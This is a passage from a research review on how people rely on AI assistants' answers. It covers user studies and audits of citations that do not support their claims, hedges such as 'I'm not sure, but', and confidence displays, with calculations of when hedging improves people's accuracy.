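| **Nahar and colleagues** | Google results, mostly with a correct answer | Factual | Rated accuracy | Rated false answers lower |
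| **Ding and colleagues** | Related or random pages behind a number | Their own | Rated trust | Trusted answers more |
| **Li and Aral** | Google's references, sometimes with one invalid link | Five of nine on policy debates | Rated trust and willingness to share | Trusted answers slightly more |

Part of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from averaging trust across right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' participants also accepted more of the right answers when they saw links. If most of GPT-4's answers to Ding and colleagues' participants were right, useful citations would have raised average trust in that study too. Many of Li and Aral's queries have no agreed answer, so extra trust can't be classed as overreliance or appropriate reliance.

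Ratings and decisions can also move in opposite directions. When Kim and colleagues added links to bare wrong answers, people rated those answers as better justified but adopted them less often. From the ratings alone, the links would have seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that splits an assistant's answer about research papers into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the papers. People trusted the language model less after using this interface than after using a version with ordinary citations, but they relied on the answers just as much.

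The choice of measure can't explain everything, because Nahar and colleagues also collected ratings and found that search results made false answers less believable. In both their study and Kim and colleagues', the pages were mostly accurate, so the evidence next to a wrong answer often contradicted it, and readers who looked at that evidence could find the mistake. Random, broken and irrelevant links also fail to support an answer, but they can at most make readers suspicious, because they contain nothing that would expose a mistake.

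*Search Arena* (2025), which analyses users' preferences between answers from AI search systems, found that people preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This evidence is correlational, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways, but it suggests that many users give credit for citations that don't support the text.

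None of these experiments tested whether people accept wrong factual answers when all the links are irrelevant. The trust studies suggest that such links would reassure people, and little would offset this if no linked page contradicted the answer. But there is little behavioural evidence. Kim and colleagues found no such effect among participants who did not open their links, although the web addresses may have made some of them suspicious.

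### How often do current citations fail?

Audits measure citations in two main ways, which *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines as follows:

**citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations**

**citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all statement–source pairs in which the source supports the statement**

In its example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The listed sources and the answer's statements form ten pairs in which the source supports the statement. The answer cites four of those pairs, so thoroughness is 4/10. An assistant could score well on accuracy by citing sources only for its safest statements.

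In the most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used a program to compare the statements in its AI Overviews with the cited pages. They checked 100 statements by hand, found that most of the program's errors were failures to detect support that was there, and corrected the overall rate of unsupported statements for this. One statement told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

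*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten web-search models from five companies on 11,200 questions from specialist forums on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and checked whether the cited papers supported the claims.

| Audit | Share of citations or cited statements that failed |
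|---|---|
| **Agnoli and colleagues** | About 43% of cited statements had no support in the cited pages |
| **Seo and colleagues** | 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source (12.3% to 44.9%, depending on the model) |
| ***OpenBioRQ*** | 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper, and another 46.7% supported the claim only in part |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the audits used questions of different difficulty and different standards for support. All three relied on software to judge most or all of the citations. Seo and colleagues' software agreed well with human raters on a sample, but they could retrieve the pages for only 63% of the citations. Agnoli and colleagues also cite an earlier study of AI Overviews on non-medical queries, which found that only 11% of claims lacked support. Failures seem common, and their frequency appears to depend heavily on the product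 and the subject.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in about a third. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, these problems included missing sources as well as misleading or incorrect ones, so the figure isn't a rate of unsupported citations.

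A model can retrieve a relevant page and still cite it incorrectly. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of a model that cites retrieved documents and found that it relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document and the model's sentence mention the same person or thing. The model could therefore cite a page about the right company even if the page doesn't contain the claim.

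An assistant can also cite a poor source accurately. In Seo and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 cited kinds of source unsuited to the subject only 8.0% of the time, but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time, often blogs. A reader who opens a cited blog may find that it says what the assistant reported and still be misinformed.

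Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported its statements and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria, so readers can't treat good citation support as a sign of accuracy. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Overviews for the riskiest questions were the most likely to have no citations at all (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

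The danger also depends on how citations fail. Seo and colleagues found that most cited pages either fully supported the claim or didn't contain it, with few cases in between. Many failed citations may therefore resemble the irrelevant links in the trust experiments more than the contradicting pages that helped Kim and colleagues' participants. A careful reader could still notice that the claim isn't on the page, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether it was true.

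## Does "I'm not sure, but..." make people more careful?

Most people don't open the sources under an answer, but a warning in the answer itself is much harder to miss. Language models sometimes warn readers with a hedge, an expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, but". Readers might respond by checking the answer, but they might also ignore the hedge as a formality or reject a correct answer.

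### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on hedges. Three of the researchers later worked on the Theta experiment with explanations and links. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues recruited US participants online and asked each person eight yes/no medical questions. Most people wouldn't know the answers, and a search engine wouldn't give them directly, but participants could use any resource they liked.

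The researchers got the AI's responses in July 2023 by asking the same questions of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine with a built-in language model. Participants saw the responses, with their links, as the output of a fictional "AI system A". Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and the correct answer to half the questions was "yes", so someone who always agreed with the system or always chose "yes" would have scored 50%.

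The final sample was 404 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to four groups:

- 104 people saw the AI's responses without hedges.
- 92 people saw a first-person hedge on half the responses, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- 94 people saw an impersonal hedge on half the responses, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".
- 114 people saw no AI responses, and nobody told them about the AI system.

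| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agreement with the AI's answer** | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| **People's accuracy** | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| **Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5)** | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| **Intention to trust the AI (1–5)** | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| **Minutes per question** | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

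People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of a hedge matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Even if one kind of hedge has a significant effect and another doesn't, the two effects may not differ reliably. When the researchers compared the two kinds directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, only in intention to trust, a questionnaire score for how willing people were to use the system.

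That score fell from 3.25 to 2.91 with first-person hedges and didn't fall with impersonal ones. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". People seem to have been less inclined to use the system, but their beliefs about its ability and integrity hardly changed (3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person ones).

### People without the AI did just as well

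People who never saw the AI were right 74.2% of the time, about as often as the most accurate AI group, and they took about half a minute less per question. They reported searching the web for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% in the group that saw unhedged answers. The AI groups may have spent some of the extra time reading the response and rating their confidence in it, which the group without the AI didn't have to do.

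This result depends on an AI that was wrong half the time. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Kim and colleagues separated the questions that the AI had answered correctly from the others:

| People's accuracy | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **When the AI was right** | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| **When the AI was wrong** | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

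All these percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the two rows don't average exactly to the overall accuracy in the first table.

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and left it almost unchanged when the AI was right, so the hedges reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. However, people who saw these hedges still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

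Splitting the results by whether the AI was right also gives a rough estimate of how accurate it must be to help. Compared with no AI, unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time to break even. With first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 58%. These estimates are based on only four right answers and four wrong ones. If the AI were right nine times in ten, first-person hedges would improve overall accuracy over unhedged answers by about three points, compared with eight when it is right half the time. Half of that three-point gain comes from a 1.7-point difference on right answers that could easily be chance.

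### The hedges carried no information

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest could expect to score 50%, the same as someone who accepted everything. The gain in accuracy therefore can't have come from using hedges to spot errors.

The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw both.

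| | First-person group, unhedged | First-person group, hedged | Impersonal group, unhedged | Impersonal group, hedged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agreement with the AI's answer** | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| **People's accuracy** | 73.6% | 75.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 92.9% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

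People in the first-person group were almost as accurate on unhedged answers as on hedged ones. They were far more accurate on both than people who saw no hedges, whose accuracy was 63.9%. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made them more careful even with the answers that the system stated plainly.

The impersonal group, by contrast, was more careful only with the hedged answers, and this caution made them less accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they were right 32.8% of the time, no better than the group without hedges (33.0%). They also accepted 94.8% of the unhedged right answers, more than the 88.5% in the group without hedges, perhaps because a plain "Yes" sounded more certain beside the hedged answers. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 200 answers, so the contrast between the two groups is only suggestive.

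Adding an impersonal hedge to an answer gained 15.2 points when the answer was wrong and lost 11.7 when it was right, so hedging every answer helps overall only if fewer than about 57% of the answers are right. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 69%. Hedging mainly on wrong answers would avoid most of the loss on right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found that, in a puzzle task, accurately placed hedges helped people reject wrong moves, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good.

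The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened every unhedged response, so readers had to work out the AI's answer from the sentences that followed. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore have come from the missing "Yes" or "No", and some of the gain in accuracy from having to read the response more closely. A version that kept the word, such as "I'm not sure, but I think yes", would separate these effects from the effect of the expressed uncertainty. The comparison between first-person and impersonal hedges doesn't have this problem, since both replaced the opening word.

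### Did people check more?

The evidence is mixed on whether hedges make people more careful before they answer. The groups with and without hedges spent about the same time on each question. More people reported searching the web in the group that saw first-person hedges than in the group that saw no hedges (27.0% against 19.1%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

People in the first-person group reported searching the web more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (34.1% against 23.0%) and basing their decision on the AI's answer less often (57.4% against 73.2%). Both differences were significant. In written comments, 13 people said the system's uncertainty led them to run their own search, and 11 said it led them to the links.

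The click records don't confirm this. People in the first-person group were no more likely to open a link when the answer included a hedge. In every AI group, people opened at least one link for roughly a third of answers, yet they said they had read the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles in the list as reading the sources. One participant wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

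Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, criticise Kim and colleagues for relying on people's own reports of whether they had used outside sources. In their experiment, a browser extension recorded the pages that 199 people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person, as some participants checked regardless of the context and others trusted the chatbot by default. The study didn't test hedges, but hedges may have little effect on people who always check or never do.

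Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges from everyday conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users were more likely to question or dispute a response that contained uncertain wording, and they leaned slightly towards asking for support rather than disputing it. This correlation fits the idea that uncertain wording invites questions, but models may hedge most on answers that users would have questioned anyway.

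### What people thought the hedge meant

Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges to explain when and why the system expressed uncertainty. More than half (102) said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it found no answer or found sources that disagreed. Another ten thought the question was inherently difficult. People who believe either of these things have a reason to check the answer.

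A small minority of participants took the hedge as a way to make the system seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. A reader who regards "I'm not sure" as a legal formality has no reason to treat the answer differently. The study had only eight questions, and people who see the phrase every day may come to view it that way more often.

The two wordings also led people to explain the uncertainty differently. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed it to the system's limits (20.7% against 7.4%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). This could explain why only the first-person hedge seemed to affect how people responded to unhedged answers, since someone who doubts the system has reason to doubt all its answers. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

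### Measuring reliance on a phrase alone

In the medical experiment, people could judge the whole response and its links as well as the hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, used a trivia game to isolate the effect of the phrase. A player sees a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer.

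The player then chooses whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying wins points if the hidden answer is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking it up scores nothing. If the gain and the loss are equal, relying makes sense only when the agent seems more likely to be right than wrong. The share of players who rely on the agent after seeing a phrase then shows how many think the phrase implies better than even odds. The points didn't affect anyone's pay.

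The researchers took the phrases that nine language models produced most often when prompted to express certainty or uncertainty, and sorted them into three strengths. Confident phrases included "I'm certain it's", moderate ones "I believe it's", and hesitant ones "I think it might be". They ran three experiments, each with 50 new participants.

In a trivia game where players never saw the answers, they relied on 95.2% of replies with confident phrases, just over half of those with moderate ones and 9.6% of those with hesitant ones. In the medical experiment, a hedge lowered agreement by only 6 to 14 points, probably mainly because participants had a full response to read and the phrase was a small part of what they had to go on. The trivia game shows how people interpret a phrase, but it greatly exaggerates the phrase's effect on an ordinary answer. It also can't show whether a phrase helps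 people catch errors, because players had no answer to check.

### The same phrase in a different context

Zhou and colleagues used the game mainly to test whether people respond differently to the same phrase in different settings. In the first experiment, players met two agents that used the same phrases, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". Greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.68 points, a small but statistically significant effect. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect (2.87 points), and "I'm here to help" had almost none.

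The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure: people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. The researchers grouped players by how much more competent the greeting agent seemed to them than the other agent, and reliance differed by 30% across the groups. This doesn't measure the effect of the greetings, because players who thought an agent competent may have relied on it for other reasons, such as how they judged its phrases.

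A friendly style may matter more when people see whole answers. Yazan and colleagues gave people either a warm or a neutral chatbot, each wrong on half the questions. People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers. That chatbot was warm throughout the conversation, which made the treatment stronger than a single greeting, and participants could see the answers they were accepting.

In the second trivia-game experiment, one agent mixed moderate phrases with confident ones, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with hesitant ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the hesitant one, according to the paper's table (its text gives 49% and 54%). "I'm pretty sure" sounds more reassuring from a speaker who usually hesitates than from one who is usually certain. Frequent hedging may therefore make a model's less hedged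 answers more persuasive, as may have happened in the impersonal group of the medical experiment. Players also liked the hesitant agent less, and 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

The third experiment changed the subject of the question:

| Reliance on replies with | Maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
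| **Confident phrases** | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| **Moderate phrases** | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| **Hesitant phrases** | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

People relied on moderate and hesitant phrases more often in the two mathematical subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people think of computers as good at calculation, even though language models produce mathematical answers the same way they produce any other text. The players may also have felt less able to answer the maths questions themselves. Whether the extra reliance was a mistake depends on how accurate a given model is at maths, which the game didn't test.

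### Hedges in other languages

The medical experiment and the trivia game were both in English and had US participants. Speakers of some languages customarily hedge far more than speakers of others, and a phrase that people use all the time may be a poor sign of how sure they are.

To test this, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people play a similar game. The participants were 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Comparing the same people in two languages removes differences between participants, such as how trusting they are.

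Language models produced the phrases when they were told to answer exam questions in each language and express their certainty. Speakers of each language then rated how certain the phrases sounded. The models largely followed each language's conventions for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were hesitant, while in English almost all were moderate or confident.

These extra hedges didn't make Japanese replies safer. People relied on replies more often in Japanese than in English, whether the phrasing was hesitant, moderate or confident. In French and German, reliance on hesitant and moderate phrases didn't differ significantly from English. An English hedge translated into Japanese might therefore give a weaker warning than the developer intended.

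The researchers also estimated the risk from confident phrases by multiplying how often people relied on them by how often the model was wrong when it used them:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **People relied on a confident phrase** | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| **GPT-4o was wrong when it used one** | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| **Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer** | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

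The risk is highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure. But the estimate covers only confidently worded answers, so it isn't the overall chance of being misled in each language. That would also depend on how often the model uses confident wording and how often people accept wrong answers despite a hedge. The estimate also combines errors on exam questions with people's behaviour on geography questions.

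Absolute rates from these games don't carry over well from one study to another. People relied on confident English phrases 66.3% of the time here and 95.2% in one of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The participants and phrases differed, so comparisons within a study are more informative.

Models' answers rarely include an expression of certainty or uncertainty unless someone asks for one. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on a plain reply such as "The answer is..." even more than on one that claims certainty. Readers seem to take an answer without a hedge as confident, so if a model rarely hedges, its wrong answers will sound confident in any language.

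### Hedges next to citations that don't match

A hedge could be most useful next to a bad citation, because it might prompt readers to open the link instead of just being reassured that it's there. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this combination with six participants in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a workshop in November 2025. They describe the findings as preliminary.

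Participants saw quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were right. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each had a source that either supported the answer or was clearly unrelated to it. Participants could open the source but couldn't search the web. They then accepted or rejected the answer.

| Answers adopted | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Source matched the answer** | 63.3% | 56.7% |
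| **Source was unrelated** | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedges reduced adoption when the source was unrelated and had little effect when it matched. The figures provide very little support for a difference between the two cases. The hedge lowered adoption by six answers out of 60 with unrelated sources and by four out of 60 with matching ones, a difference of two answers.

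The effect on checking was much larger. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted 57.8% of the answers with a matching source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. But in the medical experiment, hedges didn't increase clicks on links. Participants in the pilot may have been more inclined to open the source because they were in a laboratory and had no other way to check.

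Some of the pilot's figures are also hard to reconcile. Together, they imply that when people didn't open the source, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. Without looking, they shouldn't have been able to tell which kind of source it was. The gap may reflect the habits of a few participants or a mistake in the reported numbers.

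Even a clear result would not have shown whether the hedges made people more accurate, because Sohn and colleagues report how often people adopted answers with each kind of source, but not how often they adopted right and wrong ones. An answer with an unrelated source was as likely to be right as any other in this study, so someone who rejected it because of the source would have been wrong about half the time.

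## Which forms of uncertainty signal help, and how accurate must they be?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" casts doubt on a whole answer without showing which part might be wrong. Other signals colour the doubtful words, give a confidence percentage for each reasoning step, or give one score for the whole answer. Whether a signal helps depends on how closely it matches the model's errors and on what readers can do once alerted.

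### Choosing a car with a language model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first tested a tool that gave no uncertainty signal. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to compare pairs of sport-utility vehicles and choose one from each for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. One group used an ordinary search engine. The other 51 people used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links.

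Each person made five choices. The researchers picked the last one because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The model gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle seem smaller.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Right choice, first four tasks** | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| **Right choice, last task** | 93% | 47% |
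| **Minutes per task** | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| **Searches per task** | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| **Rating of the experience (1–5)** | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People using the language model took half as long as people using the search engine, and chose about as accurately on the first four tasks. On the last task, the 27 people who got wrong information from the model all chose the wrong vehicle, while the 24 who got accurate information all chose the right one. People rated the two tools as about equally reliable, so those who had received a wrong answer probably hadn't noticed.

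The 46-point gap on the last task shows how rarely people caught the model's error when nothing in the answer pointed to it. The researchers chose a question that this model tended to get wrong, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse language models are than search engines in general.

### Highlighting the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a similar tool and three pairs of vehicles. One group saw plain text, another saw each measurement marked in green or red, and a third saw the red marks but not the green. Red meant that the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. The researchers used GPT-3 because they couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-3.5.

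On the last task, where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw red alone. Both improvements over plain text were statistically significant. On the first two tasks, accuracy was high in all three groups.

People with highlighting did better mainly because they asked follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly, 5 of the 24 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the second task, where the tool's answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last task, where it was often wrong. Nineteen people with plain text began this way on both tasks. Only 2 of them followed up on either task, and all 19 got the last one wrong.

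According to the paper's abstract, highlighting improved accuracy without affecting other outcomes. However, the follow-up questions took some extra time. People also rated the experience slightly lower with highlighting (3.7 with both colours and 3.9 with red alone, against 4.2 without it), although these differences weren't significant.

The experiment tested highlighting under unusually good conditions. The researchers gave the model the true measurements in advance for every question except the first one on the last task. The red marks therefore fell mostly on errors, and anyone who asked again got accurate figures. An ordinary chatbot would also mark some correct figures, and it might repeat its mistake when asked again. The first two tasks contained few red marks, so the experiment provides little evidence on how people respond to false alarms. Even under these good conditions, more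 than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty scores closer to what a real product might show. The researchers didn't select answers for which the scores were accurate, and they note that such scores often remain overconfident when the model is wrong. The 192 participants, most with university degrees, each answered eight yes/no medical questions with GPT-4o mini responses, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search Google, and the researchers recorded both.

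They assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- the response without any uncertainty scores
- an **output-level** score, shown as a bar with one percentage for the whole response
- **relation-level** scores, shown in a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- **token-level** scores, shown as red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain (a token is a word or part of a word that a model generates in one step)

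| | No scores | Output-level | Relation-level | Token-level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Right answers accepted** | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| **Agreement overall** | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| **People's accuracy** | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| **Confidence in their own answer (1–5)** | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

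Token-level shading significantly raised agreement with the model, by about six points on both right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Someone who sees a few red words may assume the unmarked ones are reliable.

Shading of this kind can also mislead because it shows the probability the model gave each word, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" when the fact is certain, or give a wrong date a high probability. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers in which highlighting the parts of a model's code that people were most likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability.

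The relation-level diagram made people check less. They searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without scores. They also clicked links less often (31.8% compared with 55.7%), but the size of this drop is uncertain because the paper also reports link-click rates with the diagram of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%.

With the diagram, people searched for 15.7% of the questions the model got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. Without scores, their rate of checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So the diagram may have mainly cut searches people didn't need. But they ended up no more accurate, and some used the diagram as a substitute for checking. One said they hadn't verified anything because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

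Both the output-level score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Participants were right only about two-thirds of the time, so an average confidence of 4.25 out of 5 was probably too high, and a small drop may have brought it closer to their actual accuracy. But none of the displays significantly changed how often participants were right.

The three displays differed in appearance and in the source of their uncertainty estimates, as well as in level of detail. The bar and the diagram used percentages that the model had stated about its own response, while the shaded text used word probabilities. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs and can't show that level of detail alone caused the differences in results.

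### Why less overreliance didn't mean better-placed reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful. Each of 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

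- **Disclaimer:** every response ended with the same reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the response argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of a calculation, so people had to work out what it recommended.

The researchers counted only cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice. They measured how well people placed their reliance with a ratio:

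**appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted**

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio. Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also tended to accept less of the right advice. On the jar estimates, none of the changes significantly raised the ratio.

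A likely reason is that participants couldn't check the advice. Bo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with answers that participants couldn't look up. Participants who doubted the advice could reread the question, but otherwise had only their own first answer to rely on, and on the LSAT questions those first answers were right only 36.0% of the time. A warning made participants keep their own answer more often but didn't help them judge which answer was right.

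Accuracy on the LSAT questions rose to 46.1% with the advice and didn't differ significantly between the displays. It would have been 62.1% if people had chosen correctly whenever either they or GPT-4o had the right answer.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice. Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, it may have made people read everything more carefully. The improvement may also have been due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of three changes, once on the LSAT questions and under three definitions of reliance on the jar estimates, and only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement. They warn that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it.

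Even a better ratio wouldn't guarantee more accurate answers. Suppose people answering yes/no questions accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2. A more cautious display lowers these rates to 50% and 20%, so the ratio rises to 2.5. If the model is right nine times in ten, people's accuracy falls from 78% to 53%.

### What people think a confidence score means

A confidence score can also fail because readers misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about scores such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Several switched between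 meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but a high score may lead people to check less if they think it means the system has already verified the answer.

The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. Others saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble, or a sentence alongside source icons. The stated confidence did not depend on whether the answer was right.

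People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the stated confidence, which was arbitrary, affected people's judgement about as much as correctness did. Neither effect was large, and even answers with low stated confidence scored above the midpoint.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence signal than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. An overconfident score could therefore damage a product's reputation once users discover the wrong answers, but many users never learn which answers were wrong.

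Like the trust ratings for Li and Aral's coloured highlighting, these ratings don't show whether the signals would have changed what people did.

### How much more often must a model hedge its wrong answers?

Warnings on right answers can harm users more than warnings on wrong answers help them. The following calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these studies. Suppose that hedging an answer to a yes/no question makes people less likely to accept it, by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, and that they don't check further.

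As in the break-even formula, p is the model's accuracy. Let w be the share of wrong answers that it hedges, r the share of right answers that it hedges, and d the drop in acceptance that a hedge causes. Compared with no hedges, people's overall accuracy changes by:

(1 − p) × w × d − p × r × d

The size of the drop, d, affects the gain and the loss equally, so hedging raises accuracy only when:

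**w ÷ r > p ÷ (1 − p)**

For a model that is right 90% of the time, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so the model must hedge wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. This means more than half of the hedged answers must be wrong, since otherwise people would do better to accept them.

Of 1,000 answers from this model, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The model hedges half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, which makes 50 hedges on wrong answers and 90 on right ones. If each hedge lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points, people reject 10 more wrong answers and 18 more right ones. Their accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points, even though the model hedges wrong answers at five times the rate of right ones.

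The result changes if the hedge prompts people to check the answer instead of rejecting it. Suppose the same people look for the answer elsewhere and find the right one 90% of the time, whether or not the model was right. They correct 9 of the 10 wrong answers and lose about 2 of the 18 right ones, so overall accuracy rises by 0.7 points with the same hedges.

If a is the share of checks that end in the right answer, the requirement becomes:

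**w ÷ r > p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ a**

The table shows how many times as often the model must hedge wrong answers as right ones before hedging improves accuracy:

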